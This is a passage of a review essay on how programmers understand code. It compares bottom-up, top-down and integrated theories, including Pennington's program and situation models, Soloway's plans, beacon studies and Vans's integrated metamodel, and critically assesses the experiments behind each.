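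Pennington didn't find the number of errors alarming in itself, because at work the programmers could have looked up the answers in the listing. She thought it would be more worrying if people who made so many errors were also confident that they understood the program. She hadn't measured confidence, but from listening to the programmers who thought aloud, she suspected that some of them were overconfident.

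### Why Pennington brought in the situation model

Neither of Pennington's hypotheses predicted that function would overtake control flow. According to each, one kind of knowledge should organize a reader's memory of a program, and neither implied that this organization would change when the reader started to modify the code. Pennington introduced the situation model in the discussion of Study 2 to explain the reversal, not as an idea she had set out to test.

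Her explanation draws on van Dijk and Kintsch's 1983 theory of reading. The programmers first built a textbase, which control flow dominated because the text of a COBOL or FORTRAN program is procedural. Later, those with enough time and a reason built a situation model of cables and the space they take up, which made the purpose of the program's steps easier to understand. Comparing a computed total with a stored number seems arbitrary until the reader knows that the total is the size of the cables and the number is the size of the space. Van Dijk and Kintsch thought that readers need a textbase to build a situation model, because the textbase supplies the actions and events that need explaining. This fits the order in which the programmers' understanding seemed to develop.

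Pennington called this explanation speculative and asked for further research. Its main support was the connection in the summaries between function and the language of cables and buildings. The comprehension questions did not test knowledge of the domain. One function question was whether the program creates a report of point numbers that exceed a `DESIGN-INDEX`. A reader could answer correctly without knowing that this had anything to do with cables. The better scores after the modification therefore show that people learned more about what the program produces, but they might have done so by revising a single representation of it. Pennington was more confident about a narrower conclusion, that programmers don't build a functional representation quickly or automatically.

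She also suggested that readers might build both kinds of understanding at once if the documentation explained the domain and how the program's procedures relate to it. If so, whether readers form the program model before the situation model could depend on the materials they have.

Pennington published the experiments in *Cognitive Psychology* in July 1987, and reviewers came to describe them with fewer reservations. O'Brien's *Software Comprehension* (2003) summarizes Pennington's work as a theory in which programmers first try to form a program model and begin the situation model once part of the program model is in place. This fairly describes the explanation Pennington preferred, but it doesn't distinguish the part she tested from the part she added afterwards. O'Brien does restrict the bottom-up view by saying that it applies mainly to programmers who are unfamiliar with the domain.

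### Readers who check one world against the other

Pennington also wanted to know what distinguished good readers from poor ones, since all of them were experienced. Her final report on the project draws on recordings of the 20 programmers who thought aloud during the 45 minutes of study. She noted whether they were talking about the "program world" of instructions and values or the "domain world" of cables and buildings.

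The programmers in the top quarter tended to use a strategy that Pennington calls cross-referencing. After working out a procedure in the code, they translated it into domain terms, and if the result made no sense, they went back to find their mistake. They also worked in the other direction, checking the code for things that their ideas about the domain implied it should contain. For example, a reader who decides that a loop adds up the sizes of the cables in one space might expect a later step to compare the total with the size of the space. If there is no such step, the reader has probably misunderstood the loop.

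Programmers in the bottom quarter talked almost exclusively about either the code or the domain. Some followed the code without asking why it was written that way, and they understood the details but later made mistakes about anything more general. Others jumped to an explanation based on the domain and made many errors about the program's purpose.

The summaries give some support to this picture. Vague statements made up 30% of the weakest readers' summaries and 14% of the best readers'. The weakest readers also included slightly more statements about individual operations (20% against 16%). Pennington reports that in the recordings, the best readers moved between the two worlds more often and drew more correct conclusions about function, but she gives no figures and had not finished the analysis when she wrote the report.

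It's also unclear whether cross-referencing helps people understand a program, as Pennington believed, or whether the best readers cross-referenced more because they already understood more. Comparing the code with the domain is useful only to a reader who already has a fairly accurate idea of both. To find out, an experimenter would have to teach the strategy to some programmers and see whether they did better than others of similar ability.

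The recordings from the study period complicate the claim that control flow comes first. Throughout that period, the best readers thought about cables and buildings and used them to check their reading of the code. At the end of it, they still did better on control flow than on function, as the other readers did. For the best readers, at least, the two models probably developed together, with the program model ahead most of the time.

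## The top-down view that readers start from a guess about purpose

Programmers usually know something about a program before they open it, even if only its file name. According to the top-down view, which Ruven Brooks set out in 1983, they use this knowledge to guess the program's purpose, then search the code for evidence. Much of the research that supporters of this view cite comes from Elliot Soloway's group at Yale University, although some of it supports a different claim.

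### How readers work in Brooks's theory

Brooks wanted to explain why programs that do different jobs vary in how hard they are to understand. Tiemens (1989), in *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension*, lists three more differences the theory was meant to cover. The same calculation can be easier to follow in one language than in another, people read differently when fixing a fault than when adding a feature, and some people understand programs better than others.

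Brooks described programming as translating between domains, each with its own objects and operations. For the order-average program, the task domain contains clients and their orders. An intermediate domain might be the arithmetic of averages, and the programming domain contains variables, loops and assignments. The programmer starts with the task domain and works toward the code. A reader has to reconstruct as much of that translation as the job requires, and Brooks thought that readers also start with the task domain.

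In the top-down view, a reader forms a general hypothesis about what a program does as soon as she learns anything about it. This hypothesis leads to more specific ones, which she refines until one is specific enough to check against beacons in the code.

Suppose a sales manager complains that the average in a monthly report looks too high, and a programmer opens the order-average program, `average_order.py`. From the name alone, she forms a first hypothesis that the program computes the average order per client. If so, it must read the orders, add them up, count the clients and divide. Because the complaint is about the average, she concentrates on how the program calculates it and ignores how it reads its records. "Add up the orders" is still sales-office language, but she knows that code usually does this with a variable that starts at zero and grows inside a loop.

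Now she has something to look for. Line 7, `total_orders += quantity`, is a beacon for a running total, and line 2 sets the same variable to zero. Lines 1 and 6 count the clients in the same way, and line 12 divides the total by the count. While scanning, she also notices `inactive_clients`, which she wasn't looking for. In Brooks's theory, readers remember striking details like this and tend to use them in later hypotheses.

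The reader's hypothesis doesn't explain lines 3, 8, 9, 11 and 13, and line 14 prints `active_avg` instead of the result of line 12. She therefore revises her hypothesis and now supposes that the program reports the average over clients who ordered something. This explains the remaining lines of the calculation and also the complaint, since leaving out the clients who ordered nothing raises the average. But line 12 no longer has a purpose, because the program never prints its result. For Brooks, a reader understands a program completely only when she has matched every hypothesis to some code and every piece of code to a hypothesis. This reader would still have to find a reason for line 12 and go back to the lines that read the records.

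Brooks expected some readers to hold on to their first guess. People can rarely think of many alternative hypotheses, so they are more likely to reinterpret the code to fit their guess than to drop it. Tiemens gives the example of a program that prints numbers in ascending order. A reader will assume that the program sorts them. The numbers might have been in order to begin with, but she is unlikely to abandon her assumption just because she hasn't found a sort.

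The theory can explain all four differences that interested Brooks. A program about nuclear physics is harder than one about invoices because the reader needs more complex hypotheses, and perhaps more intermediate domains, to get from the program's task to the code. The language affects how easily she can check a hypothesis. In Pascal, a programmer can declare `PI` a constant, so the reader knows its value at once, while a reader of COBOL has to check that no later line changes it. The reader's own task determines which hypotheses she pursues, and her knowledge determines how good they are.

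O'Brien cites Robson and colleagues, who in 1991 described Brooks's theory as bottom-up rather than top-down, with beacons in the code suggesting the first hypothesis. O'Brien replies that the first hypothesis often comes from the program's name alone. This seems to be the right reading of Brooks, but the disagreement affects how to interpret the experiments. If people form their first idea of the program's purpose from the code itself, that is evidence of quick recognition, but it doesn't show that they started with a guess.

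### Plans and the conventions for using them

Brooks's reader knew what a running total usually looks like. Soloway and Ehrlich, in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), attribute such knowledge to programming plans. They took the idea from research on stories, where psychologists call general knowledge of a familiar kind of event a schema. For example, someone who reads that a character sat down in a restaurant expects a menu and a bill.

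A plan works like a form with blanks. Détienne, in *Expert Programming Knowledge*, gives the plan for a counter, which looks like this in Python:

| Blank | Usual contents |
|---|---|
| What it does | Counts how often something happens |
| Starting value | `count = 0` |
| Update | `count += 1` |
| Type | Whole number |
| Where it occurs | In a loop |

Détienne asked experienced programmers to read Pascal programs one instruction at a time and describe what they expected to find in the rest. When they saw the declaration of an integer variable called `I`, they inferred that it was a counter and that a loop would follow. After reading `I:=1`, they expected `I:=I+1`. Readers can evidently predict code they haven't seen yet, but the procedure required them to predict after every instruction, so they may have guessed more than they normally would.

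Soloway and Ehrlich's experts also know rules of discourse, the conventions programmers follow when they combine plans. For example, a variable's name should reflect its function, a program shouldn't contain code that never runs, and a variable that gets its first value by assignment should also get its later values that way. A program that breaks these rules may still run correctly, but the rules matter because readers assume the programmer has followed them.

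### Filling in a missing line

If experts rely on plans and conventions, unconventional code should mislead them even when it works. Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold tested this in *Reading a Program Is Like Reading a Story (Well, Almost)* (1983) with programmers who had taken at least two semesters of programming. Each saw one of two Pascal programs with one line left blank and had to complete it in the most reasonable way. Nobody told them what the program was supposed to do.

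Both programs average a series of numbers that ends with the marker 99999. Here is the plan-like version in Python:

```python
total = 0
count = ____
while True:
    num = int(input())
    if num != 99999:
        total += num
        count += 1
    if num == 99999:
        break
average = total / count
print(average)
```

The missing value is 0. The unplan-like version has no check to keep the marker out of the calculation, so it corrects for the marker in advance:

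```python
total = -99999
count = ____
while True:
    num = int(input())
    total += num
    count += 1
    if num == 99999:
        break
average = total / count
print(average)
```

Here the missing value is −1. If the input is 4, 8 and the marker, the total ends at −99999 + 4 + 8 + 99999 = 12 and the count ends at −1 + 3 = 2, which gives the correct average of 6. Someone who starts the count at 0 gets 12 / 3 = 4.

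| Version | Right answers | Wrong answers | Average time for a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-like | 37 | 10 | 2.26 minutes |
| Unplan-like | 3 | 41 | 3.98 minutes |

The difference in accuracy is very large. The unplan-like version is also shorter and has less nesting, so standard measures of program complexity would have predicted higher accuracy on it. Soloway and colleagues emphasize the extra time that people needed, on average, to get the unplan-like version right, but that average comes from only three people.

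The 1984 experiment used the same kind of test to compare novices with more advanced programmers. Détienne reports that the experts did better overall, but their performance dropped more than the novices' when the program was unplan-like. According to O'Brien, it fell almost to the novices' level. As the theory predicts, the experts' mistakes tended to be answers that would have been correct in a conventional program. This is good evidence that experience produces expectations strong enough for programmers to follow them instead of the code.

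The result is weaker evidence that people recognized a whole plan. Anyone with the habit of starting counters at zero would get the plan-like version right and the unplan-like version wrong without understanding either program. The theory can accommodate this because the habit is part of the counter plan, but we can't tell from the answer how much else the person understood. The result is also some evidence against the idea that experienced readers carefully work through the control flow. Someone who had traced the loop even once would probably have noticed the problem, since −99999 was visible at the top.

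In Soloway and Ehrlich's second experiment, programmers briefly saw Algol programs and then wrote down as much as they could remember. If plans help experts store a program, experts should recall its critical lines, those that make it plan-like or unplan-like, sooner and more accurately when the program follows the usual plans. Soloway and Ehrlich concluded that both experiments supported their account of expert knowledge.

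Neither experiment tests the claim that readers start from a guess about purpose. The people who filled in the missing line had no description of the program's purpose, so their expectations came from the code. Tiemens classifies Soloway's theory as mainly bottom-up, because its reader recognizes plans in the code and combines them into larger goals. O'Brien's account is more mixed, because the reader must first find a telling line in the code and think of a plan before searching top-down for the plan's other parts.

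### What experts notice

Brooks needs readers to find beacons quickly, since otherwise checking a guess would take as long as reading everything. Susan Wiedenbeck tested this in 1986 by asking experts and novices to study a program briefly and recall it. The beacon was the part of a sort that compares two values and swaps them. Tiemens gives the percentages of lines that each group recalled:

| Group | Beacon lines | Other lines |
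|---|---|---|
| Experts | 77% | 47% |
| Novices | 13% | 30% |

Experts remembered the beacon lines significantly better than novices did, and significantly better than they remembered the other lines. Novices seemed to remember the other lines better, but that difference was not significant. They tended to remember the beginning of the program, while the beacon lines were deep inside it, and the other lines included easy ones that contained only `begin` or `end`. Some experts remembered seeing a sort but not which kind, as one would expect if the beacon had suggested a general idea before they worked out the details.

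But people also remember a line better once they know it is important. The experts might have read the program from the bottom up, recognized the sort, and then remembered its central lines for that reason. Recall therefore can't show whether a line led readers to their interpretation or became memorable because of it.

Researchers in these early studies had also chosen the beacons by intuition. In *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers*, Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002) tried to find out which parts of a program readers actually use. They chose binary search, a method for finding a value in a sorted list by checking the middle item and discarding the half that can't contain the value.

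In Crosby and colleagues' first experiment, 45 programmers rated how likely individual lines were to come from a binary search. The line `mid := (high + low) div 2` scored higher than `m := (x + y) div 2`, which does the same thing with uninformative names. The most advanced programmers rated the second version lower than the intermediate programmers did, perhaps because they knew that many other programs average two numbers. The researchers suggest that novices distinguished less between lines, but the groups' patterns of ratings didn't differ significantly.

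In the second experiment, 30 intermediate and advanced programmers saw single lines of code and decided which of three algorithms each came from. For the binary search, the intermediate group was right 63% of the time and the advanced group 66%, but the advanced group answered faster. Both groups did best on the function's heading and the line that returns its result. Only these two lines contained the word `binarysearch`, so this result mostly shows that programmers can recognize an algorithm from its name.

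That still supports Brooks in one respect, because a meaningful name is an excellent source of hypotheses. *Code Beacons and the Cognitive Anchors of Code Comprehension*, a teaching text, describes the names of variables, functions and classes as the most frequent beacons and arguably the most critical. But a name is a very different kind of evidence from a swap inside two loops, because the swap is part of what the program does and the name may be out of date or wrong. Calling both beacons makes this difference easy to overlook.

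For the third experiment, Crosby and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 19 people as they read an unusual version of binary search. Nine had one semester of programming experience and the others had at least four years. After adjusting for the length of each part, the researchers found that experienced readers looked most at complex statements and little at keywords such as `BEGIN`, while novices spread their attention much more evenly. People who understood the program better also spent longer on its strangest expression, `left = right + 2`.

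Experienced readers are evidently selective. But a long look could mean that a line is informative or just that it is difficult, and the strange expression was probably both. Crosby and colleagues think that experienced readers process some beacons quickly and others slowly, so the length of a look cannot identify a beacon on its own. They also analyzed only the total attention each part received. To see whether readers were checking a hypothesis, researchers would need to know the order in which readers looked at the parts, an analysis that Crosby and colleagues left for future work.

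### Whether plans organize memory

Pennington's priming result suggests that control flow organizes an expert's memory of a short program more than plans do. This doesn't necessarily contradict the recall experiments, because plans could help people recall a program without organizing their memory of it. Someone who remembers that a loop counts clients can write `count = 0` above it without remembering that line. Recall of a plan-like program is therefore partly a test of how well people can guess its lines, which is harder to do for unplan-like programs.

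Détienne, who favors the plan view, offers a compromise. Experts also have knowledge of control structures, as some of Adelson's results suggest, and schema theory allows a loop to be a schema too. The kind of knowledge a programmer uses may then depend on the task. This is plausible, but it gives up the claim that distinguished plans from control flow. If any unit of a program can be a schema, evidence that memory follows control flow no longer counts against schema theory, so the theory predicts less.

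Other evidence suggests that the programming language matters. In a 1988 study by Gilmore and Green, programmers looked for faults in programs with some of their structure highlighted. Highlighting the plans helped Pascal programmers but did little for Basic programmers, who seemed to rely more on control flow. Gilmore and Green thought that Basic made it harder to see what each statement was for.

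Davies (1992), in *Knowledge restructuring and the development of expertise in computer programming*, noticed another difference between the groups. The Pascal programmers were computer science students, who had probably learned how to design programs, while the Basic programmers were studying engineering. Perhaps training in design, rather than the language, helped the Pascal programmers.

Davies therefore compared 72 students who had at least 18 months of experience with Basic. Half were computer scientists who had taken a two-term design course, and the other half were studying finance, accountancy or engineering and hadn't taken it. The course taught students to break problems into parts but didn't teach programming plans or require any coding. Each student looked for two faults in short programs that calculated average rainfall. Some faults were surface errors such as misspellings, some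 sent the program to the wrong line, and others broke a plan, for instance by adding the count, instead of the new value, to the sum. One version of the programs used color to group the lines of each plan, another used indentation to show control flow, and a third had neither.

The two groups did about equally well overall, finding and correcting 56% and 54% of the faults. But the students with design training did better on faults that broke plans, and the colors helped them more. They seemed to do worse on other kinds of fault as a result. These results count against Gilmore and Green's explanation, because some Basic programmers could use plans.

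In a second experiment, 48 first-year students studied a 30-line Basic program for two minutes and tried to recall it, then did this again five months later. In between, they all took the same programming course, and half also took the design course. The two groups were similar the first time, but the second time the students with design training recalled more of the lines that made up the plans. Both groups were equally good at finding faults in a separate test.

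Davies concludes that plans are not what makes someone an expert, and accuses earlier researchers of circular reasoning for using plans both to explain expertise and to measure it. The criticism is fair, particularly of recall tests that treat remembering more plan lines as a sign of skill. The experiments are less conclusive. Students with 18 months of experience aren't experts, so professionals might still acquire plans through years of practice without any course. The design course in the second experiment was optional, and the students who chose it may have differed in other ways. Davies's significance tests are also hard to assess because they appear to use far fewer independent observations than 72 or 48 people would provide.

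Even so, the second experiment makes it likely that training affects how much people attend to plans, as Pennington suspected it might for control flow. Top-down reading could also be partly a habit people learn from courses where they start with a goal and break it into parts.

### When a guess leads readers astray

Brooks's theory implies that top-down readers can't form a useful first hypothesis in an unfamiliar domain. A programmer who has never worked with reactors learns little from a file called `xenon_transient.py` and may have to read the statements. O'Brien therefore restricts the top-down view to programmers with some previous exposure to the domain, and the bottom-up view to those without it. This makes the two views compatible, but only if researchers can tell in advance how much exposure is enough.

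Misleading names should hinder comprehension more than uninformative ones. Suppose someone changes the order-average program to report the largest order but leaves the file name and `active_avg` as they were. Both names would support a reader's guess that the program computes an average, and Brooks's theory implies that she would try hard to fit the code to that guess. With names like `x` and `d`, she would have to read the calculation. Variable names misled some of Pennington's weaker readers in this way.

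Code that breaks convention causes trouble even when its names are accurate. In the missing-line test, `Count` did count the numbers, but 41 of 44 people gave it the wrong starting value. Scattered code should also cause trouble, because readers can match a hypothesis to adjacent lines more easily than to lines in several places. The zero in line 2 of the order-average program and the sum in line 7 are close enough for a reader to connect, but in a larger program they might be in different files.

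A correct guess can also lead a reader to miss something. Tiemens points out that someone fixing the format of a program's output may never form hypotheses about its input or calculations. The programmer who investigated the sales manager's complaint found the answer without looking at how the program reads its records. If the file had listed client 101 twice, the average would have been wrong for a second reason, and her search would not have led her to it.

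## The integrated view that readers switch between levels

Pennington's best readers moved back and forth between the code and the domain, and Brooks's reader revises her guess when the code contradicts it. According to the integrated view, people normally understand a program this way, and they can start with either the code or the domain. Letovsky described such a reader in 1986. Nearly a decade later, von Mayrhauser and Vans set out a more detailed theory, the integrated metamodel, in *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*.

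### Letovsky's opportunistic reader

Letovsky studied six programmers, four of them experts, as they worked on an enhancement to a 250-line FORTRAN program. *A Multi-level Code Comprehension Model For Large Scale Software* (Vans, 1996) describes his theory as having three parts. The knowledge base is what the reader already knows about programming and the problem domain. The mental model is the reader's picture of the program. Its top layer contains the program's goals, its bottom layer contains the data structures and functions in the code, and an annotation layer links each goal to the code that achieves it. The assimilation process matches the code and its documentation with the knowledge base and adds the results to one of the mental model's layers.

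Some links may be missing. A reader of the order-average program may know that it leaves out clients who ordered nothing, but may not yet have found the lines that do this. Letovsky calls such an unresolved link a dangling purpose unit.

His reader is opportunistic, meaning that she does whatever she expects to teach her the most at that moment. She might guess a goal from the file name, read two lines of the loop, and then return to her guess. Nobody can observe assimilation directly, but people who think aloud ask questions and make conjectures. Letovsky sorted the conjectures by what they were about:

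- *What* something is: `quantity` means a client's total for the month.
- *How* the program achieves a goal: it leaves out inactive clients by subtracting their number from the count.
- *Why* something is there: line 12 served an earlier version of the report.

Von Mayrhauser and Vans complain that Letovsky doesn't explain how assimilation works. Without an explanation, his theory is compatible with almost any order of reading. Their own theory partly shares this problem.

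### The four components of the metamodel

The metamodel combines Soloway and Ehrlich's account of top-down reading with Pennington's account of bottom-up reading. Three of its components are levels at which a reader can understand a program. Each level includes what she has understood so far and the process of adding to it.

The highest level is the top-down model, also called the domain model. It describes the program in terms of its application and the parts such programs usually have. Vans gives the example of an operating-systems expert who takes over a system she has never seen. She knows it must manage processes, files and memory, and that it probably uses one of a few standard methods to decide which process runs next. She only has to recognize the method, which is much quicker than working it out line by line.

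The situation model describes the code's algorithm in terms that don't depend on the programming language. The program model is largely the same as Pennington's. The fourth component, the knowledge base, supplies each level with the kind of knowledge it needs and stores whatever the reader learns. She can use what she has built at one level when working at any other.

Beacons, hypotheses and unfamiliar code can trigger a switch. Suppose a reader is going through the order-average program statement by statement. In line 13 she sees a total divided by a count, which suggests a sales average, and she switches to the domain level. There she asks which clients the average covers, and searches the code for the answer. In line 11 she finds a subtraction she doesn't recognize, so she goes back to reading statements. When she works out that lines 3, 8 and 9 count the zeros, she reaches the metamodel's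 situation level. If she then wants to confirm that no other line changes the counter, she returns to the code.

### Two meanings of "situation model"

Pennington's situation model represents the application domain. Von Mayrhauser and Vans illustrate it with a statement that subtracts `sold` from `pcboards`, which a reader understands as reducing the inventory by the number of PC boards sold. The metamodel instead puts the application domain on its own level, above the situation model. *Program understanding behavior during corrective maintenance of large-scale software* (Vans, von Mayrhauser and Somlo, 1999) describes the situation level as algorithmic and independent of the programming language. The two theories would therefore classify a reader's knowledge of the order-average program differently.

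| What the reader knows | Pennington | Metamodel |
|---|---|---|
| Line 7 adds `quantity` to `total_orders` on every pass | Program model | Program model |
| The code averages a list of numbers and leaves out the zeros | Situation model | Situation model |
| The report gives the average order among clients who ordered this month | Situation model | Domain model |

Calling the metamodel's middle level the algorithmic level avoids confusion. A separate level for algorithmic knowledge is an improvement because a reader can know that a program computes an average without knowing anything about clients. The metamodel also treats data flow differently, because it counts tracing a value through the code as a program-level action.

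The distinction is less clear in practice. When Vans explains why her engineers used the situation model least, she calls it the connection to the "real world", which is closer to Pennington's meaning. Elsewhere she gives "I bet they use a bubble sort?" as an example of a situation-model hypothesis, although a bubble sort is an algorithm. Von Mayrhauser and Vans also illustrate a switch to the top-down model with a reader who has just recognized a sort. If a sort can belong to either level, the number of switches counted in a recording depends partly on who counts them.

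### Eleven engineers at work

Vans first interviewed an engineer about how he understood code, but he tended to give textbook answers about the correct method. She then recorded 11 professional maintenance engineers thinking aloud while they worked on real assignments, usually for about two hours. Their systems typically had 50,000 to 80,000 lines of code, and a few were much larger.

Vans classified the engineers' statements by level and type of action, starting with a list of actions from Vessey's research on debugging. For example, she counted "So clearly what this does is just flip a logical flag" as forming a chunk at the program level. Researchers usually check such coding by testing whether a second judge agrees about 90% of the time. Vans mentions this check, but her account of the method doesn't give an agreement figure for these recordings.

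The table shows how each engineer's actions were divided among the levels.

| Engineer | Expert in | Task | Domain | Algorithmic | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Language | Fix a fault | 13% | 46% | 41% |
| L1 | Language | Understand code to adapt it | 18% | 32% | 50% |
| C2 | Domain | Understand a fault | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| C3 | Domain | Fix a fault | 37% | 12% | 51% |
| C4 | Domain | Track down a fault | 48% | 28% | 24% |
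| AD2 | Domain | Port and extend a program | 67% | 14% | 19% |
| AD1 | Both | Port a program | 67% | 13% | 20% |
| EN1 | Both | Add a feature | 12% | 20% | 68% |
| EN2 | Both | Add a feature | 36% | 12% | 52% |
| G1 | Both | Understand a program | 54% | 19% | 27% |
| G2 | Both | Understand one module | 17% | 10% | 73% |

Of the 3,795 actions, 37% were at the domain level, 21% at the algorithmic level and 42% at the program level. The engineers switched levels 1,502 times, or about once every two and a half actions. G2 read a module almost line by line in his session. Vans looked for recurring sequences of actions in that session and found no kind that stayed at a single level.

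The engineers thought about their application less than the domain figure suggests. Of the 1,418 actions at this level, 213 were setting a new task, 97 were choosing a strategy, and 92 were running the program or studying how it ran. AD1, for example, spent part of his session finding out whether his machine had a certain program and which libraries another one needed. He needed this information, but it has little to do with knowing what a client or an order is.

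At every level, the engineers' most frequent actions included using what they already knew, forming hypotheses and storing new chunks. Running code in their heads accounted for only about 2% of recorded actions, and Vans found no instance of anyone systematically tracing a value through the code, though the engineers may have done both without saying so.

The engineers formed 561 hypotheses. They confirmed 42%, abandoned 44% and found the other 14% to be wrong. Brooks thought readers would rather reinterpret the code than abandon a hypothesis, so the number abandoned is surprising. Vans thinks experts abandon a hypothesis when checking it would take too long. This was sometimes true of AD1, but he never returned to about half of the hypotheses he abandoned, so some of the apparent flexibility may be forgetting.

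Vans and colleagues used Letovsky's categories to sort the hypotheses of the four engineers who were dealing with faults. The engineers made 112 hypotheses about what something was, 85 about how it worked and only 9 about why someone had written it that way. Perhaps they lacked information about the reasons or didn't think they needed it. The researchers worry that people who don't know the reasons for a design may fix a fault in a way that damages the rest of the program.

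### One engineer's search for a fault

C4 was looking for a fault in a client-server program written in Pascal. He knew C and client-server systems well but was new to Pascal. He first suspected that the server was handling addresses wrongly, and confirmed several related hypotheses. His goal then became to find out why a value was being cut off in a variable. Vans and colleagues coded his next hypotheses as follows.

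| What the hypothesis was about | Level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The error's location or cause | Domain | Abandoned after 104 actions |
| A variable's structure | Program | Abandoned at once |
| The error's location or cause (three hypotheses) | Domain | All abandoned after one action or none |
| What a variable is for | Algorithmic | Confirmed after four actions |
| A variable's structure | Program | Failed at once |
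| The effect of running the program | Algorithmic | Failed after three actions |
| The order of statements or the program's state | Program | Abandoned at once |
| A variable's value | Program | Confirmed after one action |

The first row is a broad hypothesis, and the others come from C4's attempt to settle it. He tried a few explanations in the area he knew best and dropped them almost immediately. He made more progress by asking what a variable was for, which led him to a guess about how the code defined it. The metamodel describes this kind of movement between levels, which doesn't fit well with a theory in which readers finish one level before starting another.

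C4's changes of level are harder to count, because the coding scheme has a category for the cause of a fault at each of the three levels. The same suspicion could be coded as a domain hypothesis if he described it in terms of the server and as a program hypothesis if he described it in terms of a statement in the code, so some switches may only be changes of wording.

### What changed with expertise

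C1 and L1, who knew the language but not the domain, worked at the domain level less than a fifth of the time. Vans found that 57% of their switches were between the algorithmic and program levels. The four domain experts who were new to the language spread their switches more evenly. Among the five engineers who were expert in both, 44% of switches went directly between the domain and the code. Vans suggests that they could connect the two without working out the algorithm in between.

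C1 and L1 also had the two highest shares of algorithmic actions. This makes sense if a reader can reach the algorithmic level without knowing the domain, and it is probably the best evidence for treating that level as separate. But the evidence comes from two people with different tasks.

Familiarity with the particular system may matter too. Engineers who knew little about it switched 175 times on average, those with some knowledge 122 times, and those with significant knowledge 104 times. These categories involve some judgment, since Vans's dissertation puts C4 in the middle group, while Vans and colleagues say he had significant knowledge. Moving him doesn't change the order of the averages, but groups of three or four people with different assignments can't show that familiarity caused the difference.

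Vans also tested a possible measure of expertise, the number of hypotheses a person forms divided by the number of times they use knowledge they already have. Experts should have a low ratio because they know more and need to guess less. The three engineers who knew their systems best were among the four with the lowest ratios. But the two highest ratios belonged to G1 and G2, who were experts in both the language and the domain. Vans attributes this to their task, which was to understand code in general.

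### Whether anything could refute the metamodel

The metamodel lets any level become active at any time, so it allows every sequence of switches. That makes it easy to fit to a recording and hard to refute. All 11 engineers worked at all three levels, but Vans had chosen the levels before she coded the recordings and had to assign each action to one of them.

She answers that the theory does rule something out. People who read only from the top down shouldn't switch from the code up to the domain, and people who read only from the bottom up shouldn't switch the other way, so a recording with switches in only one direction would count against the metamodel. She found every possible kind of switch, with 776 switches upward and 726 downward.

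Those totals are almost bound to be similar, because a reader who moves up from the code to the domain has to move back down before she can move up again. Even a strict bottom-up reader would switch down many times, returning to the statements to read the next block of code whenever she had worked out what the last one was for. A downward switch counts against the bottom-up view only if it involves something more, such as an idea about the domain that determines which code the person reads next. C4's session probably contains such switches, but the totals don't separate them from ordinary returns to the text.

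The integrated view is also an objection to stricter theories than people actually hold. Neither Pennington nor Brooks would be surprised to see readers sometimes switch in each direction.

The engineers went straight from the domain to the code 297 times and straight from the code to the domain 249 times. They stopped more often at the algorithmic level when moving from the code to the domain, perhaps because they had to work out what unfamiliar code did before they could relate it to the application.

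Vans regards frequent switching as support for the metamodel, but if each engineer had performed the same actions in random order, the expected total would be even higher, at about 2,150 switches compared with the 1,502 she counted. The engineers evidently tended to stay at one level for a while. This suggests that the levels correspond to different activities, although someone who has just classified one statement as domain-level may also be inclined to classify the next one the same way.

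Vans and colleagues tested whether pairs of successive actions could be due to chance, and found that many were not. This shows that the actions had some order, but a pair can pass such a test by being unusually rare. C1 went from the algorithmic to the program level 29 times, which was statistically significant because a random ordering of his actions would have produced more than twice as many of these switches.

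Another problem is that Vans uses domain knowledge to explain opposite results. According to Vans, AD1 and AD2 worked mostly at the domain level because they knew the domain well enough. EN1 also knew the domain and had worked with his system for years, but only 12% of his actions were at that level. Vans supposes that EN1 already had a complete picture of the domain and didn't need to add to it. Both explanations are plausible, but if extensive knowledge can lead to either a lot of domain-level work or very little, neither result could have counted against the theory.

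Vans presents her conclusions as hypotheses, not as a validation of the metamodel, and proposes experiments that would vary one factor, such as domain knowledge, while keeping the task and familiarity with the code constant. If domain experts and novices then divided their work among the levels in the same way, the metamodel's account of expertise would be wrong. If independent judges couldn't tell algorithmic statements from the other two kinds, there would be little reason to have three levels instead of two. The metamodel would also be less plausible if domain experts who were new to a large system consistently finished a program model before using their domain knowledge.

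Another possible test is whether readers are more likely to switch levels after a beacon or a hypothesis, the supposed triggers, than at any other time. If they were not, that would cast doubt on the metamodel. Existing counts provide a partial test for hypotheses, just under half of which led directly to a switch, compared with 40% of all actions.

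## Whether control flow always comes first

Pennington's professionals did better on control flow than on function until they modified the program, but her studies did not show how much of this was due to the languages, COBOL and FORTRAN, and how much was due to the task. Later researchers asked similar questions of students, people reading code in other programming languages, and programmers doing other tasks.

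"Control flow comes first" can mean that readers build the program model before the situation model, that they can't build a situation model without a program model, or that the program model is still the stronger of the two when they finish. None of these implies the others. Someone could learn how the loop in the order-average program works on Monday and hear from a colleague on Tuesday what the report is for. She would have built her program model first, but her situation model wouldn't depend on it, and a year later she might remember only the report's purpose.

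### Students reading two styles of code

In 1991 Corritore and Wiedenbeck tested students at the start of a second programming course, who read short programs in Pascal, another procedural language. Ramalingam and Wiedenbeck report in *An Empirical Study of Novice Program Comprehension* that the students did best on questions about single operations. The program model also dominated when they read a longer program, and they made especially many errors on questions about function. According to *Extended Online Appendix*, a systematic review's table of earlier studies, the better students formed more abstract, function-based representations, but only of the short programs.

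Ramalingam and Wiedenbeck compared students' comprehension of imperative programs, which are plain sequences of steps, and object-oriented programs, which group data into classes with the routines that act on the data. Many classes have names from the domain, such as `Car`. The researchers say they tested 75 students, although the degrees of freedom in their analysis imply 97. All were in the twelfth week of an introductory course in C++, which allows both styles. Each student studied six short programs for two minutes apiece and answered five yes-or-no questions about each from memory. Three programs were imperative, including one that worked out which coins to give as change. The other three each had a single class, including one for cars with a routine that checked whether a car was over the speed limit.

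On the imperative programs, the students made fewer errors on operations and control flow than on data flow, function and state. On the object-oriented programs, they made fewer errors on data flow and function than on control flow and state. The same students read both kinds of program, so understanding the program model better than the situation model can't be a fixed trait of the reader.

The cause of the change is less clear, because the two styles were tested with different programs and different questions. One question was whether the car program compares the speed of two cars. A student who remembers seeing only one car can answer it, and the name `check_speed_limit` reveals the purpose. To say whether the car's speed is set to 25, she has to follow the number from the main program into the class. The equivalent question about the coin program, whether `Pennies` starts at zero, concerns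 a single line. Descriptive names and scattered operations are typical of object-oriented code, so these differences are partly what the researchers wanted to study. But the same names might have helped just as much in an imperative program.

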